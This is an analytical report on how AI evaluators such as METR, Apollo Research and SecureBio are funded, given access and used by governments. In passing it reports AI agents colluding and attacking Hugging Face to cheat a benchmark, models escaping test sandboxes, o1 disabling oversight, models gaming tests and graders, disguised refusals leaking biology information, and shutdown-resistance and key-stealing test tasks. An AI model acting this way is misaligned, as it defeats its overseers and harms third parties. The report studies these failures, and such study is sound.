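In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and METR published its findings on August 26. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim.

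An outside group read the records of a serious failure and published an account that differed in emphasis from the company's, which is much more than METR could do in 2023. But the investigation began after the damage was done. OpenAI had taken part in the Frontier Risk Report, published in May, which said that agents routinely overstepped their limits on hard tasks. Whatever OpenAI did with that warning didn't prevent the attack. Most capability tests would probably have missed the danger, because they measure what one agent can do, and hundreds cooperated in this attack.

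OpenAI later gave outside evaluators more access. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another assessment of its monitors, which could check whether it fixed those vulnerabilities.

METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents, in which Claude models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of real organisations. Donors who funded METR to measure what agents can do therefore also got an organisation that could investigate accidents. Nobody had listed that as a purpose of the money, and critics of hazard-specific grants say such grants rarely provide general benefits of this kind.

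### Apollo Research and scheming

Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 included some of these tests. In one, Apollo gave the model a goal and led it to believe that its developers were monitoring it and would shut it down for pursuing that goal. The model tried to switch off the monitoring in 5% of runs. Tests like this show what a model can do under strong pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

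The best-documented case of an evaluator advising on a release is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo had tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, either inside the company or outside. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version, saying it had largely fixed the underlying flaw. This covers all three levels, since Anthropic gave Apollo access, cited its finding and released a different version from the one Apollo had warned about. Apollo's advice may not have caused the change, though. Anthropic had its own reasons to fix a model that followed bad instructions too readily, and might have done so without Apollo.

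Apollo has since worked with OpenAI on a remedy. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports joint tests that found behaviour consistent with scheming in models from across the industry, and an early training method to reduce it. Their later work raised a problem for every kind of evaluation, because models behave differently when they recognise a test. As reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, models can also come to favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked. A high score in a dangerous-capability test, or a reassuringly low one, may then partly reflect what the model has inferred about the test.

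Donors paid to start Apollo Research, and Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had given it about $4.6 million by May 2024. Early on, it had a contract with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop tests for deception, and it tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before launch. By December 2024 it was working with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting with Amazon and Microsoft. Yet its *18 Month Update* (2024) said it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropic funders, and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

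Apollo now also offers a product called Watcher and has received a grant from the industry's AI Safety Fund. This suggests its income is a mix of donations, contracts and product revenue. The share of each in 2026 is unclear, so it is hard to say how much of Apollo's recent work can be credited to philanthropy.

### Too little time, or the wrong version of the model

Early access to a model can be less useful to evaluators if they have little time to test it. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that METR, Apollo and a third outside laboratory, Pattern Labs, had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). But METR complained that it had less time with o3 than with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.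 METR thought more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model, and it noted that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. It concluded that "pre-deployment capability testing is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself." OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

Which version of the model evaluators get matters as much as how long they have to test it. A manager at SecureBio, who works in a different division from its AI evaluators, had the impression that companies often allow only a short test before a release, or provide the model only with its safeguards switched on. If the model refuses to answer biology questions, evaluators can't measure what it knows or predict what would happen if a user got round the refusals.

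Testing with safeguards on can still be informative. SecureBio reported that when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model would appear to refuse a dangerous question, then solve a closely related problem in a way that gave the requested information anyway. The safeguards did not work on those tests, and testing the model without them would not have revealed that.

Companies now have a further reason to restrict access, because some outside tests have gone wrong. On August 3, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation run on simulated networks. OpenAI has since said it will work with institutes, evaluators and other companies on stricter practices for such tests, including clearer rules on when to stop and whom to notify. Some of these changes are plainly necessary, but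 they will also make outside testing slower and more expensive, and give companies more grounds to refuse it.

### Evaluators inside the building

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. If the companies kept these promises, they would address several of these complaints, because evaluators could see a model earlier than the last few weeks before release and ask the people who trained it what worries them.

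Anthropic acted first, giving six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of its internal tools on October 15. The trade press described this as employee-level access, for example in Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The assessment of Anthropic's research speed was a separate project that began before the pledge.

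Anthropic made an odder choice for its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had objected to arrangements like this, in which an embedded evaluator also does substantial business with the company it assesses. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

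OpenAI announced its version on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of models). The evaluators described their own conditions in some detail, notably in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

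| Evaluator | Company | Size and length | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, from October 15 | Risks from Anthropic's AI systems | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Not announced | Training, deployment and staff practice | Anthropic pays, and is a business partner |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models subvert their developer's control | Only approved employees; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
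| METR | OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not announced | Model internals during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

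Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which will discourage the people evaluators most want to hear from.

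Apollo's publication rights are similarly restricted. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If a redaction or a refusal to confirm something weakens Apollo's conclusions, Apollo may say so. Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These disclosure rights are the best part of the agreements, because readers can at least judge how much the evaluators were unable to check.

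OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This reply is less convincing because OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the credible partners but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a later promise, made in a White House accord on independent assessment, and did not mention the September pledge.

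By late November, Anthropic had come much closer to keeping its promise than OpenAI had. The focus of the assessments at OpenAI had also changed. All four concern alignment, monitoring or safeguards, and none is mainly about whether a model could help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack. Donors first paid for tests of what models can do, and the companies are now inviting the same evaluators in to study what models are inclined to do and whether anyone would notice.

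### Would the companies have paid for this anyway?

OpenAI gave a third laboratory, Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), the same kind of early access to o3 as METR and Apollo. Irregular is a commercial security company that tests AI models for developers, and it raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. AI developers could therefore get at least some testing of their models' hacking ability without donor funding.

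There are other signs that companies will pay. SecureBio says that developers typically pay for its AI team's model evaluations, and that OpenAI covered the costs of the GPT-5.5 evaluation. Anthropic is paying Accenture. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's embedded assessment looks a lot like contract work.

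Companies seem most willing to buy work they can use themselves, such as finding a flaw before customers or attackers do. A public finding that a company's safety argument is inadequate is harder to sell to that company. METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations, published such a finding in May. The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report would have had little reason to pay for assessments of their rivals, and no American developer would have paid METR to test DeepSeek's models and publish the results. Companies chose to work with METR, which suggests that they valued its judgement, but that judgement is valuable partly because they did not pay for it.

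Irregular's example doesn't show what would have happened without donors. Donor-funded groups may have helped create the demand Irregular now serves, since METR was testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic before outside testing was routine. But the Hugging Face attack might have forced companies to hire outsiders regardless of what donors had done.

The comparison suggests that donors' money was easiest to replace in cyber testing, which has the clearest commercial market. Hacking was also the largest category in the traceable grants from Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, with 41% of the money. But most of those grants paid for public benchmarks, and a security firm working for one client has little reason to publish its tests for others to use.

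## Have governments taken up the funded work?

Governments have used donor-funded tests since 2024 and now pay some of the groups that donors helped build. They have been slower to attach legal consequences to test results. The European Commission has some of the strongest powers to do so, but it could not use them until August 2, 2026.

### The tests of Claude and o1

The clearest case of government uptake dates from autumn 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before each model's release. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Cybench and LAB-Bench, the hacking and biology benchmarks that Open Philanthropy had paid for through its 2023 call.

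The joint reports show only the American institute using the two benchmarks, although Coefficient Giving has credited both governments with using them. The British institute used its own hacking challenges and a mixed set of software tasks. It didn't publish its biology results, so it may have used LAB-Bench privately. The table gives the main scores from the report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), with the source of each set of tasks.

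| Test | Institute | Source of the tasks | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | American | Stanford, with money from the 2023 call | 45% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench (improving AI models) | American | Stanford, before the call opened | 48% | 49% |
| Hacking challenges, easiest level | British | The institute's own experts and a public competition | 79% | 90% |
| Software engineering | British | METR and others | 50% | 67% |
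| General reasoning | British | METR and others | 57% | 58% |

In the two hacking rows, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. On Cybench, which a private donor paid a university to build, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including all those the other models solved and three cryptography challenges that they did not. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes in the original competitions. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were.

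The scores were also noisy. The earlier report on Claude (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gave it 32.5% on Cybench, and the report on o1 gave the same model 35%, a difference of one challenge. On the British institute's "apprentice" challenges, which call for one to three years' professional experience, Claude rose from 36% to 46% between the two reports. Solving one more challenge would be enough to explain that rise, since the set had also shrunk from 14 challenges to 13. The second report also gives o1's score at this level as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. These discrepancies do little harm in a research exercise, but they would matter a great deal if a law attached a penalty to a score.

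The American institute also improved LAB-Bench. FutureHouse had tested models without tools, so the institute gave them software for handling DNA sequences. With the software, Claude did slightly better than human experts on the sequence questions. It matched them at reading tables without the software. The institute then rewrote 200 sequence questions so that o1 and the other models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one from a list. Scores generally fell, although some wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

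The institute was still uncertain how o1's skill in biology would translate into real-world risk, and it suggested studies in which people do laboratory work with a model's help. Active Site ran its donor-backed trial of this kind the following summer. The institute may not have prompted that trial, since others had already proposed one, but the government's testers and the donors had both concluded that such studies were needed.

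### What the tests changed

Both reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable for release. The institutes had limited time with each model. The British institute said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability. Both institutes received an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools.

The institutes shared initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before each model's release, but neither report records any change that a company made in response. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), the American institute got past the model's safeguards in most cases with publicly known tricks, and the British institute could routinely do so. The institutes published this report on November 19, four weeks after the model's release. They published the o1 results on December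 18, 13 days after that model's release. OpenAI's system card for o1 mentions the government tests but not their findings.

All of this testing was voluntary. OpenAI describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary and says the work has led to practical security improvements, including through joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because a company has good reason to fix a flaw that a government tester has found in private.

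The American institute would probably have managed without Open Philanthropy's grants, but more slowly. Cybench's challenges came from four existing competitions, and the British institute took 15 of its own challenges from another competition. Stanford adapted the Cybench challenges so that agents could attempt them and software could score them, though the American institute still had to fix bugs in some. A ready-made test is valuable to a small team with a few weeks' access to a model. For AI research, the American institute had no test from the call to use, so it turned to MLAgentBench, which Stanford researchers had published in October 2023.

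### What the British institute built itself

The British institute relied much less on the open call. It built Inspect, a software library for running tests on AI models, and released it for free. The American institute then moved Cybench and MLAgentBench onto Inspect, and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call encouraged applicants to make their tests compatible with it.

The institute's hacking tests were also mostly its own. Of the 47 challenges in the joint tests, experts inside and outside the institute had written 32 in private, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. The institute rated each challenge by the sort of attacker who could solve it, from a technical non-expert to a well-resourced nation state. This resembles Open Philanthropy's 2025 request for scores set against particular kinds of attacker. But the institute had only two challenges at expert level and none at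 the two nation-state levels, so in 2024 it could not have detected the abilities that worry governments most.

UK AISI has since built harder tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports results on simulated attacks with many steps, where an agent has to keep going after the first break-in. These resemble the test of a whole attack that Open Philanthropy is paying Dawn Song's group at Berkeley to build. The two governments still work together, and in 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

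METR is the exception to this self-reliance. The British institute adapted just over half of its software and reasoning tasks from METR's collection, and took most of its estimates of human completion times from METR's timings. In one of METR's tasks, an agent must keep a program running while an opponent tries to shut it down. o1 succeeded in 11% of its attempts and Claude in 21%. In another, the agent must build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that steals users' access keys. o1 succeeded in 30% of its attempts and Claude in 60%.

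These tasks are more directly relevant to the danger of a model escaping its developers' control than almost anything traceable to the 2023 call. METR's task suite dates from 2023, and its team was part of the Alignment Research Center for most of that year, so Open Philanthropy's general support for the centre probably paid for some of the suite. If so, one of the donor's more useful contributions to government testing came from an unrestricted grant whose public description doesn't mention testing.

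METR has continued to supply governments with tools. It released Hawk, its system for running very large numbers of tests, as open-source software, and says at least one government unit uses it.

Apart from using METR's tasks, the British institute mostly worked in parallel with donor-funded projects rather than building on them. The Americans made more use of donor-funded work. Donors considering a new public benchmark should therefore probably think first of governments with small testing teams, because a well-staffed institute will write its own private tests whatever donors do.

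### Governments as customers

Some governments now pay groups that grew on philanthropic funding. METR receives money from the British institute and from a contract with the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. Under that contract, METR helps with methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems.

SecureBio (2026) reports that CAISI had commissioned biological threat evaluations from it before the European Commission chose it for similar work in February 2026. The European award is part of the largest public tender in this field with a known price, worth €9.08 million according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

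The Commission split the tender into six lots. Five cover particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth is for software that runs tests on agents. Contractors on the five danger lots build models of how the harm could happen, set thresholds, adapt public tests and write new ones that only the Commission can see. They also run more complex studies on request. The tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (European Commission, 2025), ties the work to the Commission's legal power to investigate AI models.

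FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the weapons lot for three years. FAR.AI's *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists its partners as SecureBio and SaferAI, a group that models AI risks, and includes Nemesys Insights among the subcontractors. SecureBio and Nemesys had both received grants from the AI Safety Fund. Philanthropy was not the only route into this work, though, as the consultancy Technopolis Group is working on the lot for wider social harms.

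SecureBio's tasks include fitting the Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework. AI companies helped pay for the test, and the Commission, which supervises those companies, will now use it. But models already outscore most virologists on it, so it no longer offers reassurance that a model lacks expert knowledge. The private tests that SecureBio will write for the Commission are likely to be more useful, but they will be harder for outsiders to check, which limits how far they can settle public arguments about risk.

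The whole tender is modest, at roughly $10 million. That is about the size of Open Philanthropy's September 2025 grant to RAND for Canary, and less than half of what Open Philanthropy spent through the 2023 call. The average lot is about €1.5 million, or about €500,000 a year for each danger if the other lots last as long as FAR.AI's. One laboratory trial like Active Site's would cost more than the average lot provides.

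Donors have added to this public money. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records $500,000 to FAR.AI, also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and $200,000 to Apart Research, another AI safety group. Both grants were for manipulation tests for the AI Office, and together they equal about two-fifths of the value of an average lot. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, thought the nonprofits needed the money before the Commission's powers took effect in August.

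These grants are easy to defend as a way of meeting a deadline, but they also mean that private donors paid for part of a regulator's preparation. A government that sees donors cover the shortfall has less reason to budget properly next time. Founders Pledge argues that the British, American and European bodies all have to rely on outside expertise to do their basic jobs. That describes the European office well but the British institute rather poorly, since the institute has written many of its own tests.

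Founders Pledge also gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, a research network, for a public dashboard built on the network's common format for recording test results, which CAISI has adopted. It gave another $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and press work to defend the country's AI safety institutions, because it believes political support for them has weakened. The second grant makes sense, since much of the benefit of supplying a government institute with tests would be lost if the institute closed, but it pays for political advocacy rather than for measuring what models can do.

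### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the clearest requirement for testing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for risks of large-scale harm, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act lets developers do this themselves. Companies can also sign a code of practice from July 2025 to show that they comply, which commits them to having qualified independent evaluators test their models too.

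The code lets a company skip the outside evaluation only if its model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception gives donors' work some legal effect, because each competent evaluator makes it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't find one, even if that evaluator is never hired.

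The Commission can also test models itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, and since August 2026 it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law sets no score that a model must stay below, so officials will have to argue from the evidence in each case. The thresholds that FAR.AI and the other contractors propose could therefore matter more than their tests.

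American rules require less. According to Founders Pledge, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that directs the government to test frontier models for hacking ability before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. The order covers one danger, and Founders Pledge mentions no test result that would block a release.

The White House accord of September 2026 is an even weaker testing requirement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI presented its embedded assessments by METR, Apollo and others as a way of keeping its promise under the accord.

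Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit need not involve a capability test, since an auditor can check whether a company follows its written safety policy by reading documents and interviewing staff. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how demanding the work can be when the auditor understands the subject. A large accounting or consulting firm would find it easier to hire enough people, but could offer a much less thorough review.

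Two California bills deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. Certification was voluntary, so a developer that failed would have gone without that protection. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct, but it would not have required any company to hire an auditor.

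### Did the funded groups shape these rules?

There are several signs that funded groups have had contact with governments, but few that they have directly influenced them. Apollo Research's *An Overview Of Our Current Governance Efforts* describes private demonstrations and briefings on scheming and evaluation-based policies. Apollo met members of the European AI Office and CAISI, among others, but these meetings alone don't show whether officials took its advice.

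Donors could also have influenced the law through other grantees. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for evaluations as a tool of government. He thinks opponents can easily use this against both. His example is SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety later published the virology test with SecureBio, helped draft the bill while he had a role in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost a lot of support because of it.

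When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction made a model's release depend on a particular test result, and he worried that regulators and companies were getting used to seeing alarming scores and doing nothing. The AI Act has since given the Commission the power to act, but does not require it to act at any given score.

The European contracts are the best evidence of influence. METR advises the AI Office on how to assess loss of control, and FAR.AI and SecureBio will help it decide how much assistance with a weapon is too much. They won those roles after the Act passed, so they did not write the law, but they have some influence over how it is applied. For Illinois and the White House accord, the main evidence of influence is that both call for independent scrutiny, which donor-funded groups had been demanding and supplying for years. This evidence is weak because accountants and insurers also favor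 independent audits.

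## Can evaluators stay independent of the people who fund them?

Evaluators have a reason to please whoever funds them. A foundation can decline to renew a grant, a company can choose a more lenient evaluator for its next model, and a government can lose interest after an election. The company being tested usually has the most to lose from a bad result, and it also decides whether the evaluator gets access to the model before release.

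| Who pays | Example | The pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million to Epoch AI in October 2026 | The evaluator studies what one funder cares about, and the funder may have its own ties to a company |
| Company employees | Gifts from Anthropic staff to SecureBio | The donors' wealth rises and falls with the company under test |
| Tested company | OpenAI's payment for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 | The evaluator wants the next contract |
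| Company-linked foundation | The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million to SecureBio | The organisation hopes for a renewal, even if the money pays for other work |
| Government | METR's contract with the European AI Office | Priorities follow politics, and some results stay secret |

Government funding has caused the fewest visible problems so far, perhaps because there has been so little of it. Its main drawback is secrecy. Epoch AI, which has advised both the British government and the European AI Office, says it can't always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics. Governments also want their own AI companies to do well, so a national institute might not welcome bad news about a domestic firm, though no evaluator appears to have reported such pressure.

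### METR's rule

METR keeps the greatest distance from company money. It has long refused payment from AI companies, and its donation page now adds that METR cannot accept gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." The words "at the direction of" matter because many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds. The donor pays into an account at a charity and later recommends where the money should go, so the charity is formally the giver.

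METR's donation policy used to be looser. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, it said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Employees of the companies METR assesses could therefore have supplied almost half its budget.

METR's donation page doesn't explain the change, but the sums involved have grown. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and its co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. Many of the company's staff care about AI safety, so evaluators are an obvious cause for them to support. An evaluator that came to rely on their gifts would depend on people whose wealth its findings could reduce.

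The rule costs METR money, because it now turns away donations from some of the people who understand its work best and could most easily afford to support it. In the same appeal, METR said that its main constraint was hiring, and that fundraising limited hiring because AI companies were offering such high pay.

METR still accepts free use of the companies' models for evaluations, research and engineering. This has financial value, because METR would otherwise have to buy access or do less work. METR probably could not refuse free access altogether, because only the companies can supply their unreleased models, but it could in principle pay for the models it uses in ordinary research.

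### When the tested company pays

Apollo Research has nearly the opposite policy. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. Apollo thinks evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, where testers are paid for their work. It won't accept payment that depends on the result, and it won't take other grants or investments from an organisation it tests or expects to test. Staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation.

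There is a good argument for charging AI companies for evaluations. When an evaluator works for free, its donors pay for testing that a rich company could afford. A fee for a defined piece of work is also less likely than a large gift to make the evaluator feel indebted, because the company knows what it has bought. Epoch AI similarly tries to charge at least what industry consultants would for its commercial projects, so as not to subsidise its partners.

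Charging fees leaves Apollo dependent on repeat business. It can refuse a payment that depends on this year's result, but a company that dislikes the result can still hire another evaluator next year. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The change makes it easier to raise money from investors. Apollo's published norms bar investment by the companies it tests, but not by those companies' shareholders.

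SecureBio comes between the two. It says it asks for-profit firms to cover its costs in some engagements and takes no funding in others, and that it states which in every public report. It follows a standard called AEF-1, which it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Developers see a report before publication to point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private, withholds the answers to others, and gives companies only summary scores, so that they can't train a model to pass particular questions.

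Epoch AI learned the value of such terms when it made FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, under a contract that lacked them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and holds the solutions to all but 50. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the score, but it can't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

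Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and its score on the benchmark in December. Fortune (2025) reported that the link became a scandal after one of Epoch's contractors complained online that contributing mathematicians had known nothing about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch acknowledged in its own clarification that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it had failed to tell all of them.

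Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Critics replied that a company holding the problems could also benefit without training on them, by scoring many small experimental models and keeping whatever changes raised the score. An outside test that the company sees only once per release would help it far less. The 50 problems with withheld solutions were meant to allow an independent check, but Epoch was still preparing them a month after o3's score appeared. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

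FrontierMath measures general ability rather than dangerous capabilities, but the lesson for donors is the same. Epoch had approached several potential funders before OpenAI agreed to pay, and the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. One outsider estimated the cost at between $400,000 and $2 million, which is within the range of grants that Open Philanthropy offered in its 2023 call. But that call excluded tests of a chatbot's written answers, so FrontierMath would probably not have qualified, and the company with the strongest interest in the result paid instead. In March 2025, two months after the row over OpenAI's funding, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

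### The OpenAI Foundation's gift to SecureBio

In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million for its Detection division, which looks for new pathogens by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio plans to use the money to get usable results three days after collecting a sample instead of fourteen, and to extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities. A separate SecureBio division tests AI models, including OpenAI's.

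The foundation and the company are separate organisations but closely tied. The foundation's endowment is a stake of about a quarter of the company, and their boards are almost identical. The gift grew out of a conversation in May 2025 between Jeff Kaufman, who leads the Detection division, and Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman told his colleagues about the call, they mainly responded that OpenAI might start by not making models that could help attackers create pandemics. Shavit and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, later moved to the foundation, where the talks continued.

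In his published defence of the grant, Kaufman took two objections seriously, the first being that SecureBio might soften its criticism of OpenAI's models. He answered partly by pointing to how SecureBio is organised. Its Detection and AI divisions have separate leaders, budgets and work to deliver. The foundation's money is in its own account and can't pay for AI work, a condition both sides wanted. Neither Kaufman nor anyone else in Detection reviews the AI team's evaluations before publication. The AI team encouraged him to take the money because they didn't expect it to affect their work.

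He thought the strongest evidence came from April 2026. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, after months of encouraging signs but before the foundation had decided on the grant. The AI team's leaders knew about the talks, but they still reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question while giving the information in another form, and that it beat every human expert they had tested on their written biology questions.

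This is good evidence that the team could publish bad news at an awkward moment. It is weaker evidence about harder cases, because a company can use a report like this to repair its safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A recommendation to cancel a release would have been a harder test for both sides. It is also impossible to know how the report would have read without the grant. Kaufman said he was less worried about an explicit threat than about SecureBio gradually becoming more generous without anyone asking it to. He asked readers to point out unfair praise, as well as unfair criticism from staff who were overcorrecting. He also promised to speak out, and if necessary resign, if anyone used Detection's funding to pressure the AI team.

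His second concern was that better defences against pandemics might let AI companies take more risks. He thought this effect was real but small, since the grant does nothing about most of the harm an attack would cause. He worried most that OpenAI might use the gift as political cover when people asked it to make a larger sacrifice. But he thought a foundation seeking good publicity had better options, such as paying for free museum visits or rebuilding schools after storms, because many people still regard engineered pathogens as science fiction.

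One critic replied that a journalist could easily portray SecureBio as too close to OpenAI, and that SecureBio would do more good by calling for AI development to slow down or stop. The critic argued that the whole AI race depends on people deciding that their small contribution is justified whatever the wider effects. Kaufman agreed that development should slow down and said he donates more than half his income to efforts to slow it. But he didn't see how refusing the grant would slow OpenAI, which by the critic's account was already racing ahead recklessly. He also thought technical reports that opened by condemning AI companies would lose their readers.

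The critic's most practical suggestion was that a funder serious about independence would have given several years of money at once. SecureBio had asked for one year, which Kaufman conceded might have been a mistake. The short term matters because the gift is so large. The foundation is paying about thirteen times as much per year as Open Philanthropy did with its 2024 general support, which came to $4 million over three years. When the year ends, SecureBio will have to find a comparable donor or ask the same one again.

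Kaufman also estimated that turning down OpenAI-linked money alone would have delayed Detection's work by about six months. Turning down money linked to the other AI companies as well, which to him meant mainly Anthropic employees and probably Coefficient Giving, would have made fundraising extremely hard. He thought the division would then have had to shrink drastically or do less valuable work to please the remaining donors. He is an interested party, and his estimate is for pathogen detection, which costs much more than testing models. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it was open to some gifts from their employees in 2025. Few evaluators can expect a $17 million award from donors outside the field.

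### Control of access

Kaufman thinks funding is a smaller problem than the companies' power to decide who tests their models and on what terms. An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a strong incentive to describe the current one in ways the company will like. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as something its members may use "where appropriate", which leaves the choice with them.

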